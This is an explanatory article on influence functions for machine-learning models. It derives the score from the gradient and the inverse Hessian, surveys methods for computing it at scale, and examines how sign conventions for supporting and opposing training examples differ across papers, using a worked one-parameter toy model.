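# Signed influence scores: how a training example's effect on test loss is estimated, and what its sign means for a prediction

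## What does it mean to say that a training example influenced a prediction?

An influence function estimates how much one training example affected a model's output on one input. The model is usually a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories. It learns from a training set of examples, each pairing an input with a label, such as a photograph with the word "dog" or a film review with the word "positive". Every example helps set the classifier's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, but the parameters don't record which examples shaped which predictions. Influence functions trace a prediction back through the parameters to the training examples and give each example a score, whose sign indicates the direction of its effect.

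A training example influenced a prediction if the model would have predicted something different without that example in its training set. Koh and Liang (2017) use this counterfactual meaning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Suppose a spam filter gives an email a 90% chance of being spam, and a second filter, trained on all the same messages except one, gives it 85%. Including that message raised the predicted probability by five percentage points. An influence function estimates how changing the training data would affect the prediction for a given input, whereas many other methods of explaining predictions keep the model fixed and vary the input, for instance to find which words in a review most affect its classification.

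### Loss, gradient and Hessian

Training means choosing parameters that make the model's errors on the training set small. Write θ for the parameters, z for an example and L(z, θ) for the loss, a number that measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on z. Given n examples, training looks for the θ that minimises the average loss:

(1/n) · [L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

Most classifiers produce a probability for each possible label, and their usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the example's label. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.8 gives 0.22, and 0.2 gives 1.61. The test loss is the same loss computed for an input outside the training set, using either its true label or the label the model predicted. The model's confidence, p, is the probability it assigns to its predicted label, so the test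 loss at that label is −log p, which rises whenever confidence falls.

A classifier with a single parameter θ can illustrate these quantities. It gives the label 1 the probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), and it is trained on ten examples that differ only in their labels, eight of them 1 and two of them 0. The average loss is lowest when p equals the share of 1s, 0.8, which makes θ about 1.39. The trained model always predicts 1, with a confidence of 0.8.

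The gradient, ∇L, is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. A positive slope means that raising the parameter would raise the loss. In the ten-label model, each 1 has a gradient of −0.2 and each 0 has a gradient of 0.8, so a larger θ would lower the loss on the 1s and a smaller θ would lower the loss on the 0s. At the minimum, the ten gradients sum to zero (8 × −0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 0). The parameters move when an example is removed because the remaining gradients no longer sum to zero.

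How far the parameters move depends on the Hessian, H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. The sharper the curve, the less the parameters have to move to bring the gradient back to zero. The ten-label model has only one parameter, so its Hessian is a single number, p(1 − p) = 0.16.

### Training again without one example

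Leave-one-out retraining answers the counterfactual directly by training again on the other n − 1 examples and measuring what changed. Removing one of the 1s lowers the ten-label model's confidence in the label 1 from 0.8 to 7/9, or about 0.778, while removing one of the 0s raises it to 8/9, or about 0.889. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) defines the leave-one-out influence as the test loss after the removal minus the test loss before it. For a test example labeled 1, that difference is about +0.028 when a 1 is removed and −0.105 when a 0 is removed.

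This procedure works for any kind of model, including models with no gradients to compute, but covering all n training examples takes n + 1 training runs. The textbook chapter *Influential Instances* applies it to a model that predicts the sex of penguins, where 222 training examples mean a manageable 222 retrainings. The chapter then considers a model that takes a day to train on 1,000 examples. Retraining it once per example, one run after another, would take almost three years. Koh and Liang call the procedure "prohibitively slow", and when they wanted retrained neural networks to compare with their estimates, they used a network with only 2,616 parameters and a tenth of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that retraining a large language model once per example is infeasible.

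A neural network usually starts from random parameters and is trained on its examples in random order, so two runs on identical data can end with different confidence in the same prediction. A single retraining therefore mixes the effect of the missing example with the effect of this randomness. Averaging over many runs separates the two. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the number of models needed for one example grows at least as fast as 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation allowed in the estimate, so halving σ takes about four times as many models.

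### A small change of weight

Influence functions avoid retraining by asking about a much smaller change. Every example enters the average loss with the same weight, 1/n. Upweighting an example z means adding a small extra weight ε to its loss, so that training minimises

(average training loss) + ε · L(z, θ)

Setting ε to −1/n cancels the example's original weight, which amounts to removing it. (The remaining sum is still divided by n rather than n − 1, but a constant factor does not move the minimum.) As ε goes from 0 to −1/n, the models form a continuous path from the existing model to the one that leave-one-out retraining would produce. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes retraining as a finite step along such a path of reweighted models. The influence function takes the slope of the path at ε = 0 and extends it in a straight line.

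The slope takes little compute because it requires only the gradients and Hessian of the trained model, so one training run is enough for all n examples. In the ten-label model, adding a weight of 0.01 to one of the 1s raises p from 0.8 to about 0.802, and the initial slope is 0.2 per unit of weight. Removing that example corresponds to ε = −0.1, for which the linear estimate is p = 0.78, while retraining gives 0.778. For one of the 0s, the slope is −0.8, and the linear estimate after removal is 0.88, while retraining gives 0.889.

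These errors are visible because one example in ten is a tenth of the data. In a set of 55,000, removing one example is a step of only 1/55,000, and a linear approximation is likely to be much more accurate over such a small step. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) gives this as the reason to expect good estimates for single removals. It contrasts them with removing a fixed fraction of the data, which is a large change however big the dataset. The argument assumes that the model is at a well-behaved minimum, which is true of the ten-label model but generally not of a neural network.

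Removing a training example and slightly reweighting it are different interventions, even when the model is at a perfect minimum. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that influence has no definite value until someone specifies the behaviour to measure, the change to make to the example, and the process that turns the change into a new model. They tested this on a clothing-image classifier simple enough to have a single best set of parameters, so they could compute the effects of removal and upweighting accurately instead of estimating them. The two interventions still ranked the training examples differently. An influence function gives the effect of a tiny reweighting, but people mostly use it to estimate the effect of removal.

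### From robust statistics to neural networks

The idea is much older than deep learning. Robust statistics studies how much a few bad observations can distort an estimate. In a sample of ten incomes, for example, one very high income can greatly raise the average while barely changing the median. The statistician Frank Hampel introduced the influence function to measure this sensitivity. The Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Obituary* (2018) describes it as the approximate effect on an estimate of "inserting, deleting or modifying a single observation". *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) treats it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. According to *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025), Louis Jaeckel developed a closely related tool, the infinitesimal jackknife, in 1972 while working on standard errors.

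A second line of work began with regression, the fitting of a line or a plane to data. In *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, Cook (1977) proposed deleting each data point in turn and measuring how far the fitted coefficients move. For linear regression this takes almost no extra computation, because an exact formula gives the result of every deletion from the fit to the full data. One of Cook's examples used American employment figures for 1947 to 1962. The year furthest from its fitted value, relative to its standard error, was 1956, but deleting it would have changed the fit far less than deleting 1951. A point's distance from the fit therefore doesn't determine how much it influences the fit. Cook also gave a version of the measure for the predicted value at one chosen input. This is close to the modern question, but Cook's measure is a squared distance, so it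 has no sign.

Under deletion, a data point has either full weight or none. Cook's *Assessment of Local Influence* (1986) considered the weights in between. It plotted two data points whose complete deletion would have the same effect, but whose effects differed sharply when their weights changed only slightly. Li and colleagues later found the same difference between deletion and small weight changes in their clothing classifier. Cook notes that Daryl Pregibon had already adapted deletion diagnostics to logistic regression, a simple classifier that produces probabilities.

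Most of this work used small datasets. Koh and Liang mention a 1980 experiment with 24 observations and 10 parameters. They brought the method to modern classifiers by applying it to the loss on a single test input and showing how to estimate the scores without writing out the Hessian, which would be far too big to store for a large network. One of their tests used 55,000 handwritten digits and a model with 7,840 parameters.

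Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, applied the method to text. They trained BERT, a neural network for language, to judge whether a film review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. They computed the test loss using the label the model had predicted and flipped the sign of Koh and Liang's derivative, so a positive score means that removing the training example should lower the model's confidence in that label. Scoring 10,000 training examples against one test input took about ten minutes on a single graphics card, while leave-one-out retraining would have required 10,000 further training runs.

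Researchers have since applied influence functions to language models, using rougher approximations of the Hessian to make the computation feasible. Sindlinger and colleagues, who tested three such approximations on models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), still describe the leave-one-out effect as what influence functions are meant to estimate. They also list reasons for doubt, including that neural networks usually violate the formula's assumptions and that the leave-one-out effect itself varies considerably with the randomness of training.

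### One score for each pair

An influence score describes the effect of one training example on one test input's prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd define influence as a function of both the training example and the test input. A training set of 10,000 examples therefore has 10,000 scores for one test input and another 10,000 for a second, and an example's two scores can differ.

Han and colleagues present the training examples with the most positive scores as supporting a prediction and those with the most negative scores as opposing it. Whether an example supports or opposes depends on the test input. In the ten-label model, removing one of the 1s raises the test loss from 0.223 to 0.251 for a test input whose true label is 1, but lowers it from 1.609 to 1.504 for a test input whose true label is 0. The same training example therefore supports the answer 1 in the first case and opposes the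 answer 0 in the second.

The sum of an example's scores over many test inputs is a reasonable guide to whether the example helps or harms the model's performance on those inputs. But an example that strongly supports half of the predictions and strongly opposes the other half may have a total near zero, just like an example that has no effect.

An example's influence also depends on the rest of the training set. With eighty 1s and twenty 0s, the model's confidence is still 0.8, but removing a single 1 now lowers it by about 0.002, compared with about 0.022 for the model trained on ten labels. The removed example is identical in both cases, but the larger set has ten times as many 1s, so removing one changes the prediction less.

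## How does the chain rule turn a shift in parameters into a change in test loss?

The chain rule gives an influence score by multiplying two rates of change: how fast the parameters move as a training example gains weight, and how fast the test loss changes as the parameters move. If a parameter rises by 1.25 for each unit of added weight, and the test loss falls by 0.2 for each unit the parameter rises, then the test loss falls by 0.25 for each unit of added weight. The first rate is harder to find because there is usually no formula for the parameters, which are defined only as the values that minimise the training loss.

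### How far the parameters move

Write R(θ) for the average training loss, L(train, θ) for the loss on the training example in question, and θ(ε) for the parameters that minimise the reweighted objective:

R(θ) + ε · L(train, θ)

The gradient at a minimum is zero, so for every ε

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε · ∇L(train, θ(ε)) = 0

At ε = 0 this says that ∇R = 0, which is the first assumption: training has reached a minimum.

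The next step is to differentiate the equation with respect to ε. The left side is zero for every ε, so its derivative is zero too. Its first term changes only because the parameters move, and the Hessian gives the change in ∇R for a given movement, so the derivative of that term is H · dθ/dε. The second term is a product. Its derivative is ∇L(train) plus ε times the rate at which ∇L(train) changes, and the latter part vanishes at ε = 0. This leaves

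H · dθ/dε + ∇L(train) = 0

The influence formula differentiates a gradient, so the loss must have second derivatives. The hinge loss, which some classifiers use instead of cross-entropy, has a corner where its slope jumps. When Koh and Liang applied the formula to it directly, they considerably overestimated the effects of removing examples. When they rounded off the corner for the influence calculation only, their estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining.

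Solving for the movement of the parameters gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

This requires H to have an inverse, which it does if the training loss curves upward in every direction around the minimum. If the loss is flat in some direction, the parameters can move in that direction without increasing the loss, and the equation no longer determines where they end up.

The derivation also assumes that θ(ε) is a smooth path. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) justifies this with the implicit function theorem, which gives conditions under which an equation defines one quantity as a smooth function of another. If the objective is smooth and strongly convex (its curvature stays above some positive amount), then it has exactly one minimum for each small ε, and that minimum moves smoothly as ε changes. Koh and Liang also derive the same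 formula another way, by approximating the training loss around the current parameters with a quadratic, adding the small extra weight, and moving to the new minimum.

The ten-label model's gradients of −0.2 and 0.8 both equal p − y, where y is the example's label. The tutorial *Influence Functions and the Hessian Estimation* derives this rule for logistic classifiers in general. Dividing the size of each gradient by H gives the rate at which θ moves as that example gains weight. Adding weight to a 1 raises θ at a rate of 0.2/0.16 = 1.25, and adding weight to a 0 lowers it at a rate of 0.8/0.16 = 5.

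### From the parameters to the test loss

When a model has many parameters, each of them contributes to the change in test loss, and the chain rule adds up the contributions. Suppose that extra weight on a training example moves two parameters at rates of 0.3 and 0.5, and that the test loss has slopes of 2 and −1 in those parameters. The test loss then changes at a rate of 2 × 0.3 + (−1) × 0.5 = 0.1. The notation ∇L(test)ᵀ stands for this operation of multiplying matching entries and adding the results:

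dL(test)/dε = ∇L(test)ᵀ · dθ/dε = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

This is Koh and Liang's quantity, I_up,loss, the rate at which the test loss changes as the training example gains weight. The influence score S has the opposite sign, so that it matches the effect of taking the example away:

S = ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

Removing the example means setting ε to −1/n. The last assumption is that this step is small enough for the slope to stay roughly constant. The change in test loss is then approximately the slope times the step, (−S) × (−1/n) = S/n. A positive score therefore predicts that removing the example will raise the test loss, and a negative score predicts that it will lower it.

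### The ten-label model in full

When the ten-label model predicts 1 for a test input and the test loss is computed at that label, the test gradient is −0.2, the same as for a training example labeled 1. Each 1 in the training set scores (−0.2 × −0.2)/0.16 = 0.25, and each 0 scores (−0.2 × 0.8)/0.16 = −1. Dividing these scores by n = 10 gives the predicted changes in test loss.

| | Removing a 1 | Removing a 0 |
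|---|---|---|
| Training gradient | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Influence score S | 0.25 | −1 |
| Predicted change in θ | −0.125 | +0.5 |
| Change in θ after retraining | −0.134 | +0.693 |
| Predicted change in test loss | +0.025 | −0.1 |
| Change in test loss after retraining | +0.0282 | −0.1054 |

Both predictions for the test loss have the right sign but are too small, by 11% for removing a 1 and 5% for removing a 0. The prediction for a 0 is closer even though its estimate of θ is much worse, because two errors partly cancel. The formula underestimates how far θ rises, but the test loss flattens as θ rises, so a straight line overestimates how much the loss falls for a given rise. When a 1 is removed, θ falls and the test loss steepens, so both errors make the prediction too small.

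The ten scores sum to zero (8 × 0.25 − 2 × 1 = 0). This happens at any exact minimum of the average training loss, because the training gradients sum to zero there. A test input that has supporting examples must therefore also have opposing ones.

Halving the step cuts the straight line's error to about a quarter. Removing half of a 0's weight should lower the test loss by 0.05 but actually lowers it by 0.0513, an error of 0.0013, compared with 0.0054 for complete removal. Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, prove a general version of this result for the estimated parameters. For small enough reweightings, their bound on the error grows with the square of the reweighting's size, which they measure by how much it changes the average gradient and Hessian. The bound also grows steeply as the training loss gets flatter, so it guarantees little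 for a model whose loss is nearly flat in some direction.

With eighty 1s and twenty 0s, each label has the same score S as with ten labels, but the formula predicts that removing one label changes the test loss by S/100 instead of S/10. For a 0, the predicted fall is 0.01, and the actual fall after retraining is 0.01005.

The same formula also estimates the effect of adding an example. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) sets ε to +1/n, which amounts to adding another copy of the example to the training set. Because the formula is linear in ε, it gives adding and removing an example equal and opposite effects. Retraining the ten-label model shows that the actual effects differ slightly in size. Adding a 0 raises the test loss by 0.095, while removing one lowers it by 0.105. The formula estimates a change of 0.1 in each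 case.

### What each factor measures

The training gradient, ∇L(train), measures how much the example's loss changes with a small change in each parameter. In the ten-label model, the gradient for a 0 is four times as large in magnitude as the gradient for a 1, because the model gives the label 0 a probability of only 0.2.

The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts that pull into a shift in the parameters. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples. In a simple film-review classifier with one parameter per word, a review adds to the curvature for a word's parameter only if it contains that word. If one word occurs in half of the reviews and another in one review out of a thousand, then, other things being equal, the loss curves 500 times as sharply for the common word's parameter. The same pull therefore moves the rare word's parameter 500 times as far.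 That parameter meets less resistance because moving it would worsen the predictions for few other reviews.

Parameters can also affect each other's resistance, and this can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose a model has two parameters and the Hessian

[1, 0.8]
[0.8, 1]

The training loss then has a curvature of 1.8 when the two parameters move by equal amounts in the same direction, but only 0.2 when they move in opposite directions. Let the training gradient be (0.5, 1) and the test gradient (1, 0). Both entries of the training gradient are positive, so a gradient step on this example alone would lower both parameters. But lowering them together would sharply increase the loss on the other data. With extra weight on the example, the second parameter therefore falls and the first rises to compensate, at a rate of 0.83. The test loss rises with the first parameter, so the score is −0.83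 and the example opposes the prediction. Multiplying the two gradients without the Hessian would give +0.5, the opposite sign.

The test gradient, ∇L(test), measures how sensitive the test loss is to each parameter. A parameter can move a long way while barely affecting the score if the test loss hardly depends on it. The test gradient is the only factor that involves the test input, so the parameters' estimated shift is the same for every test input. Grosse and colleagues point out that the chain rule also works for other quantities that depend smoothly on the parameters. They replaced the test loss with the log-probability a language model gives to a particular reply.

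### Computing the scores

H⁻¹ is hard to compute for a large model. With d parameters, the Hessian has d² entries. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, estimate that forming it from n training examples takes around nd² operations and inverting it takes around d³. Koh and Liang's digit classifier has 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian has about 61 million entries and a computer can invert it directly. The largest language model that Grosse and colleagues studied has 52 billion parameters, and its Hessian would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries.

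The scores don't require the whole inverse, only its product with a gradient. The Hessian is symmetric, so the multiplication can start from either end of the formula. Starting from the training end would take a new inverse-Hessian product for every training example. Starting from the test end takes just one:

s = H⁻¹ ∇L(test)

Each training example's score is then sᵀ∇L(train), which takes only multiplication and addition. In the ten-label model, s is −0.2/0.16 = −1.25, and multiplying it by −0.2 and 0.8 gives the scores of 0.25 and −1. For 10,000 training examples, computing s first replaces 10,000 difficult calculations with one.

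Neural networks need a further adjustment because their loss may curve downward in some directions and their Hessians may have no inverse. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* describes the standard remedy. This remedy replaces the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation with no downward curvature, and adds damping, a positive constant on the diagonal that makes the matrix invertible. In the ten-label model, damping of 0.016, a tenth of the curvature, would reduce the score of a 1 from 0.25 to 0.227.

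Two of the usual methods for finding s are iterative and never write out the matrix. They rely on the fact that H times a vector is the rate at which the training gradient changes as the parameters move along that vector, which a program can compute about as cheaply as a gradient. The conjugate gradient method looks for the vector s that satisfies Hs = ∇L(test), and improves its guess in steps that each pass through all the training data. Stochastic estimation takes much cheaper steps, using one random training example or a small batch each time. The version that Koh and Liang used, known as LiSSA, repeats the update

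new s = ∇L(test) + (I − H) · old s

where I is the identity matrix. The update stops changing s once Hs equals ∇L(test). In the ten-label model it starts at −0.2 and goes to −0.368 and then −0.509, and after 25 updates it is within about 1% of −1.25. Each update removes 16% of the remaining error because the curvature is 0.16. In a direction with a curvature of 0.001, the same accuracy would take about 4,600 updates. Koh and Liang used 5,000 updates for their digit classifier and averaged ten runs to reduce the noise.

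EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, instead approximates the matrix with one that is easy to invert. It treats the layers of a neural network as independent and builds each layer's part of the Gauss–Newton matrix from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the full matrix would have a trillion entries, while the two small matrices have a million each. EK-FAC then re-estimates the curvature along each direction these matrices define. This preparation happens once per model, and each new test input then needs only some matrix multiplications. Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as LiSSA, and orders of magnitude faster when they had several test inputs. They measured accuracy against a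 modified form of retraining that keeps the network close to its existing parameters and predictions.

It is less clear how much accuracy EK-FAC loses. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that its error is much smaller than LiSSA's for large models, but their analysis assumes that EK-FAC finds exactly the right directions and errs only in the curvature along them. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) improved on EK-FAC with ASTRA, a method that uses EK-FAC to speed up the iterative updates and needs hundreds of them instead of thousands. For a convolutional network, a common design for images, ASTRA's scores averaged over several trained models had a rank correlation of 0.6 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. They also found that the flat directions, where iterative methods converge most slowly,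 were essential for good estimates. *Influence Functions and the Hessian Estimation* tests a cruder shortcut, keeping only the diagonal of the Hessian, on a simple digit classifier like Koh and Liang's. It gave much poorer predictions than conjugate gradients. In the two-parameter example above, that shortcut would have produced a score of +0.5 instead of −0.83.

Once s is available, scoring the training set still takes one gradient per training example. Grosse and colleagues estimate that doing this for a language model's full training data would take as much compute as the original training. They therefore searched only part of the data and compressed the test inputs' vectors so that they could handle many in one pass. Sindlinger and colleagues instead stored a short random summary of each training gradient, which they could reuse for any later test input. These choices can affect the results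 more than the choice between EK-FAC and its simpler predecessor, K-FAC. On 16 pairs of test sentences, K-FAC and EK-FAC ranked the training sentences almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.97. The rankings from sharing passes and storing summaries correlated at only 0.20 to 0.75.

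## Why is the derivative negated, and why do papers disagree about the sign?

Negating the derivative makes a positive score mean that a training example supports the prediction. When the ten-label model predicts 1, the raw derivative is −0.25 for each 1 in the training set and +1 for each 0, even though the 1s make the model confident. Both versions carry the same information, and papers published in the same year differ on which they use. Someone who computes scores with one paper's formula and interprets them with another paper's explanation can mistake every supporting example for an opposing one, and vice versa.

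### Three minus signs

The minus sign in dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(train) comes from solving for the new minimum, so authors can't choose to leave it out. An example's gradient points towards higher loss on that example. Giving the example extra weight makes training lower that loss, so the parameters move against the gradient.

Removing a training example takes away its weight of 1/n, so ε = −1/n, which introduces another minus sign. The estimated change in test loss is the slope times ε, so the two minus signs cancel and the formula for the effect of removal has none.

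The remaining minus sign, in the definition S = −I_up,loss, is purely a convention that gives the score the same sign as the change in test loss when the example is removed.

Minus signs are easy to omit by mistake. *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) omits the minus sign from its equation for how the parameters move but includes it in the next equation, so its final formula is correct. Grosse and colleagues include it in their formula but omit it from their step-by-step description of the computation. Code written from that description alone would rank the most strongly opposing training sequences first.

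### Two choices in every convention

A sign convention combines two choices. One is whether the score describes adding an example (or giving it more weight) or removing it. The other is whether a rise or a fall in the test loss counts as positive. In the ten-label model, the formula predicts that adding a 1 lowers the test loss by 0.025 and that removing a 1 raises it by 0.025. The same supporting example can therefore receive either sign:

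| | A rise in loss counts as positive | A fall in loss counts as positive |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the example | −0.025 | +0.025 |
| Removing the example | +0.025 | −0.025 |

The sign depends on whether the score describes adding or removing the example, and on whether a rise or a fall in test loss counts as positive. Changing one of these choices flips the sign, and changing both restores it. Koh and Liang's raw derivative describes added weight and counts a rise as positive, so supporting examples get negative scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd's leave-one-out influence also counts a rise as positive but describes removal, so supporting examples get positive scores. *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (2023) uses the same removal-based definition, so it treats examples with negative scores as harmful.

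In *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees*, Sharchilev, Ustinovsky and colleagues (2018) study models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They define influence in two ways, and both choices change from one definition to the other. The first definition is the test loss before removing an example minus the loss after retraining without it. The second is the derivative of the test loss with respect to the example's weight. A positive value means a harmful example under both definitions. For one of the 1s in the ten-label model, the removal version gives 0.223 − 0.251 = −0.028 and the derivative gives −0.25.

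The order of subtraction therefore determines the sign only if it is also clear which models are being compared. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in an appendix to *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* that one training example "can yield positive or negative influence depending on the paper". They attribute the disagreement to the order of subtraction. By their account, Koh and Liang subtract the original model's loss from the changed model's, while Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, do the reverse. Ye and colleagues say they follow Koh and Liang.

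But the changed model is different in each case. Koh and Liang's derivative compares the original model with one that gives the example more weight. Ye and colleagues consider the model without the example, and Pruthi and colleagues consider the model after a training step on it. Ye and colleagues' standard score is therefore positive for supporting examples, as is Pruthi and colleagues' score, while Koh and Liang's raw derivative is negative for them.

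### What a positive score means in each paper

Koh and Liang use both signs. Their formula is the raw derivative, but they negate it when they compare their estimates with retraining, and they define the most helpful training images as those with the highest negated values. They also negate it in a test on hospital records, where they trained a classifier to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted. They had removed 20 children from the data, leaving only four, three of whom had been readmitted, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set.

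For one of those errors, each of the four children in the training set had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. The three readmitted children had large negative scores, and the fourth had a large positive one. Anyone who read the raw derivative as a measure of support would have blamed the fourth child for the error, even though that child's record moved the model towards the right answer.

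Han and colleagues negate the derivative and then standardise the scores for each test input by subtracting the average score over the training set and dividing by the standard deviation. At an exact minimum the average is zero, so standardising changes only the scale. If training stopped short of a minimum, the average may not be zero, and a weakly supporting example can get a negative standardised score. They suggest that stopping early may add the same constant to every example's score. Subtracting the average would then remove that constant.

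In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) include the minus sign in their definition of influence and explain that a training example then has positive influence if giving it more weight lowers the test loss. S has the same sign convention.

Pruthi and colleagues' method, TracIn, gives the same sign without using a Hessian or removing any examples. It tracks the test loss during training and adds up how much it falls at every step that uses the example. With ordinary gradient descent, each step contributes roughly the step size times ∇L(test)ᵀ∇L(train), which is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. However, TracIn does not estimate S. In their exact form, its scores for one test input sum to the total fall in test loss over training, whereas influence scores sum to zero at an exact minimum. If the ten-label model started at a confidence of 0.5 and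 ended at 0.8, its TracIn scores for a test input labeled 1 would sum to 0.693 − 0.223 = 0.47.

Pruthi and colleagues call supporting examples proponents and opposing examples opponents. They chose these words over "helpful" and "harmful" because a test example may be mislabelled, and lowering the loss on a wrong label isn't helpful. They also discuss a method that calls examples excitatory or inhibitory and explains the prediction instead of the loss. As a result, they say, excitatory examples are proponents when the model classifies the test input correctly and opponents when it doesn't. Grosse and colleagues, like Hammoudeh and Lowd, list the two pairs of terms as equivalent, so the terms are no more reliable a guide than the sign.

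Grosse and colleagues' formula looks almost the same as Koh and Liang's raw derivative, including the minus sign in front, but a positive value has the opposite meaning. Grosse and colleagues measure the log-probability of a language model's reply, which is minus the cross-entropy loss on it. This reverses the sign of the test gradient, and therefore of the score. A positive score means that adding the training sequence would make the reply more likely.

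Two papers from 2026 start from the raw derivative but adopt opposite sign conventions. *TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, 2026) studies models that classify a row of a table by reading other, labelled rows as part of their input. It fits a linear model to the larger model's internal representations of the rows and uses the linear model to compute influence. It states Koh and Liang's derivative, then defines its score as minus that derivative, so that a positive score marks a helpful row.

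Jørgensen and colleagues keep the raw derivative, as Zhu and Cangelosi did in 2025, so a positive score marks a harmful example. They relabelled a fifth of the 9s in a set of handwritten digits as 4s and averaged each training image's score over the test images that the model misclassified. Almost 90% of the relabelled images scored above 0.5, compared with 0.4% of the others. If the derivative were negated, as in S, those relabelled images would score below −0.5, and a search for high positive scores would miss them.

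Sometimes a positive score indicates neither support nor opposition. *Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions* (Grens, Simões and colleagues, 2026) applies influence functions to the European Space Agency's Ariel mission, which will study the atmospheres of planets around other stars. Their true spectra are unknown, so the test loss can't be computed. The paper uses the predicted value instead and omits the usual minus sign, so a positive score means that removing the training example would raise the predicted value. We don't know whether the higher value would be more accurate.

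When the predicted value is a classifier's confidence, leaving out the minus sign has the opposite effect and gives supporting examples positive scores. Adding weight to one of the 1s in the ten-label model raises confidence by 0.2 per unit, so its score without the minus sign is 0.2. Grens and colleagues' convention would give it a score of −0.2, because removing it lowers confidence.

| Work | What the score measures | A positive score means the example |
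|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang, formula | Rise in test loss as the example gains weight | opposes |
| Koh and Liang, figures | The same quantity, negated | supports |
| Sharchilev and colleagues | Fall in test loss on removal, or rise with added weight | opposes |
| Han and colleagues | Fall in test loss at the predicted label with added weight, standardised | supports (relative to the average) |
| Barshan and colleagues (RelatIF) | Fall in test loss with added weight | supports |
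| Pruthi and colleagues (TracIn) | Fall in test loss at training steps that use the example | supports |
| Grosse and colleagues | Rise in the reply's log-probability when the example is added | supports |
| Ye and colleagues, standard formula | Rise in test loss on removal | supports |
| Benihaddadene and colleagues (TICDA) | Fall in test loss with added weight | supports |
| Jørgensen and colleagues | Rise in test loss with added weight | opposes |
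| Grens and colleagues | Rise in predicted value on removal | raises or lowers a value, with no judgement of quality |

### Checking the sign of any code

A program's convention shows up in an example's self-influence, its score on its own loss. Using one training example as both the training and the test input makes the two gradients identical, so

S(train, train) = ∇L(train)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

If H is positive definite, which means that the training loss curves upward in every direction, the self-influence cannot be negative. With v = H⁻¹∇L(train), the self-influence equals vᵀHv, which is the curvature of the training loss along v times the squared length of v. Both factors are positive unless the gradient is zero. In the ten-label model, the self-influence is (−0.2)²/0.16 = 0.25 for each 1 and 0.8²/0.16 = 4 for each 0. The raw derivatives are −0.25 and −4.

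The same conclusion follows without calculus. Suppose giving an example more weight raised the loss on that example. The new parameters would then do worse than the old ones on the example and no better on the average training loss, which the old parameters minimised. The old parameters would therefore have a lower reweighted objective than the new ones, which is impossible if the new ones minimise it.

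The check consists of passing a training example to the code as both inputs and looking at the sign of the result. A positive result means that positive scores indicate support, and a negative result means that negative scores do. This works without knowing which of the two choices the programmer made. For a neural network, the check is reliable if the code uses the damped Gauss–Newton matrix, which, as Grosse and colleagues point out, is always positive definite. With an undamped Hessian, self-influence can have either sign, so it helps to try several examples. A mixture of signs suggests that the matrix isn't positive definite or that the estimates are too noisy.

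The check also requires the code to use the same label and the same loss for the training and test gradients. Code that computes the test loss at the predicted label, as Han and colleagues do, would give an example labelled 0 in the ten-label model a score of −1 instead of +4, because the model predicts 1. Using an example that the model classifies correctly, but without near-certainty, avoids this problem and keeps the gradient large enough to measure. The check should use scores that have not yet been standardised. It fails for a score that measures a predicted value, like that of Grens and colleagues, because an example's score on itself then has the sign of its prediction error.

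Some methods depend on self-influence having the right sign. Barshan and colleagues divide each score by the square root of the training example's self-influence. If they had used the raw derivative, they would be taking the square root of a negative number. Benihaddadene and colleagues show that self-influence in their linear model is the squared prediction error times the example's leverage, which measures how strongly the example can pull the fit towards itself. Neither factor can be negative, so self-influence can't be either.

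Koh and Liang describe the raw derivative of an example's own loss as approximating the error on that example after its removal, which leaves out a minus sign. The omission doesn't matter to anyone who ranks examples by absolute value. But people use high self-influence to find wrong labels, and sorting the raw values from highest to lowest would put the most suspicious examples last.

The score that Ye and colleagues propose has the same form as self-influence. They tune the model on validation data, a separate set of labelled examples, until the gradient there is close to zero. They then drop the term that contains this gradient and keep one in which the training gradient appears twice. If the matrix is positive definite, the score is never negative, so it cannot separate supporting examples from opposing ones. In their image experiments, they treat examples with large scores as mislabelled,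 although a large positive value of their standard formula would indicate strong support.

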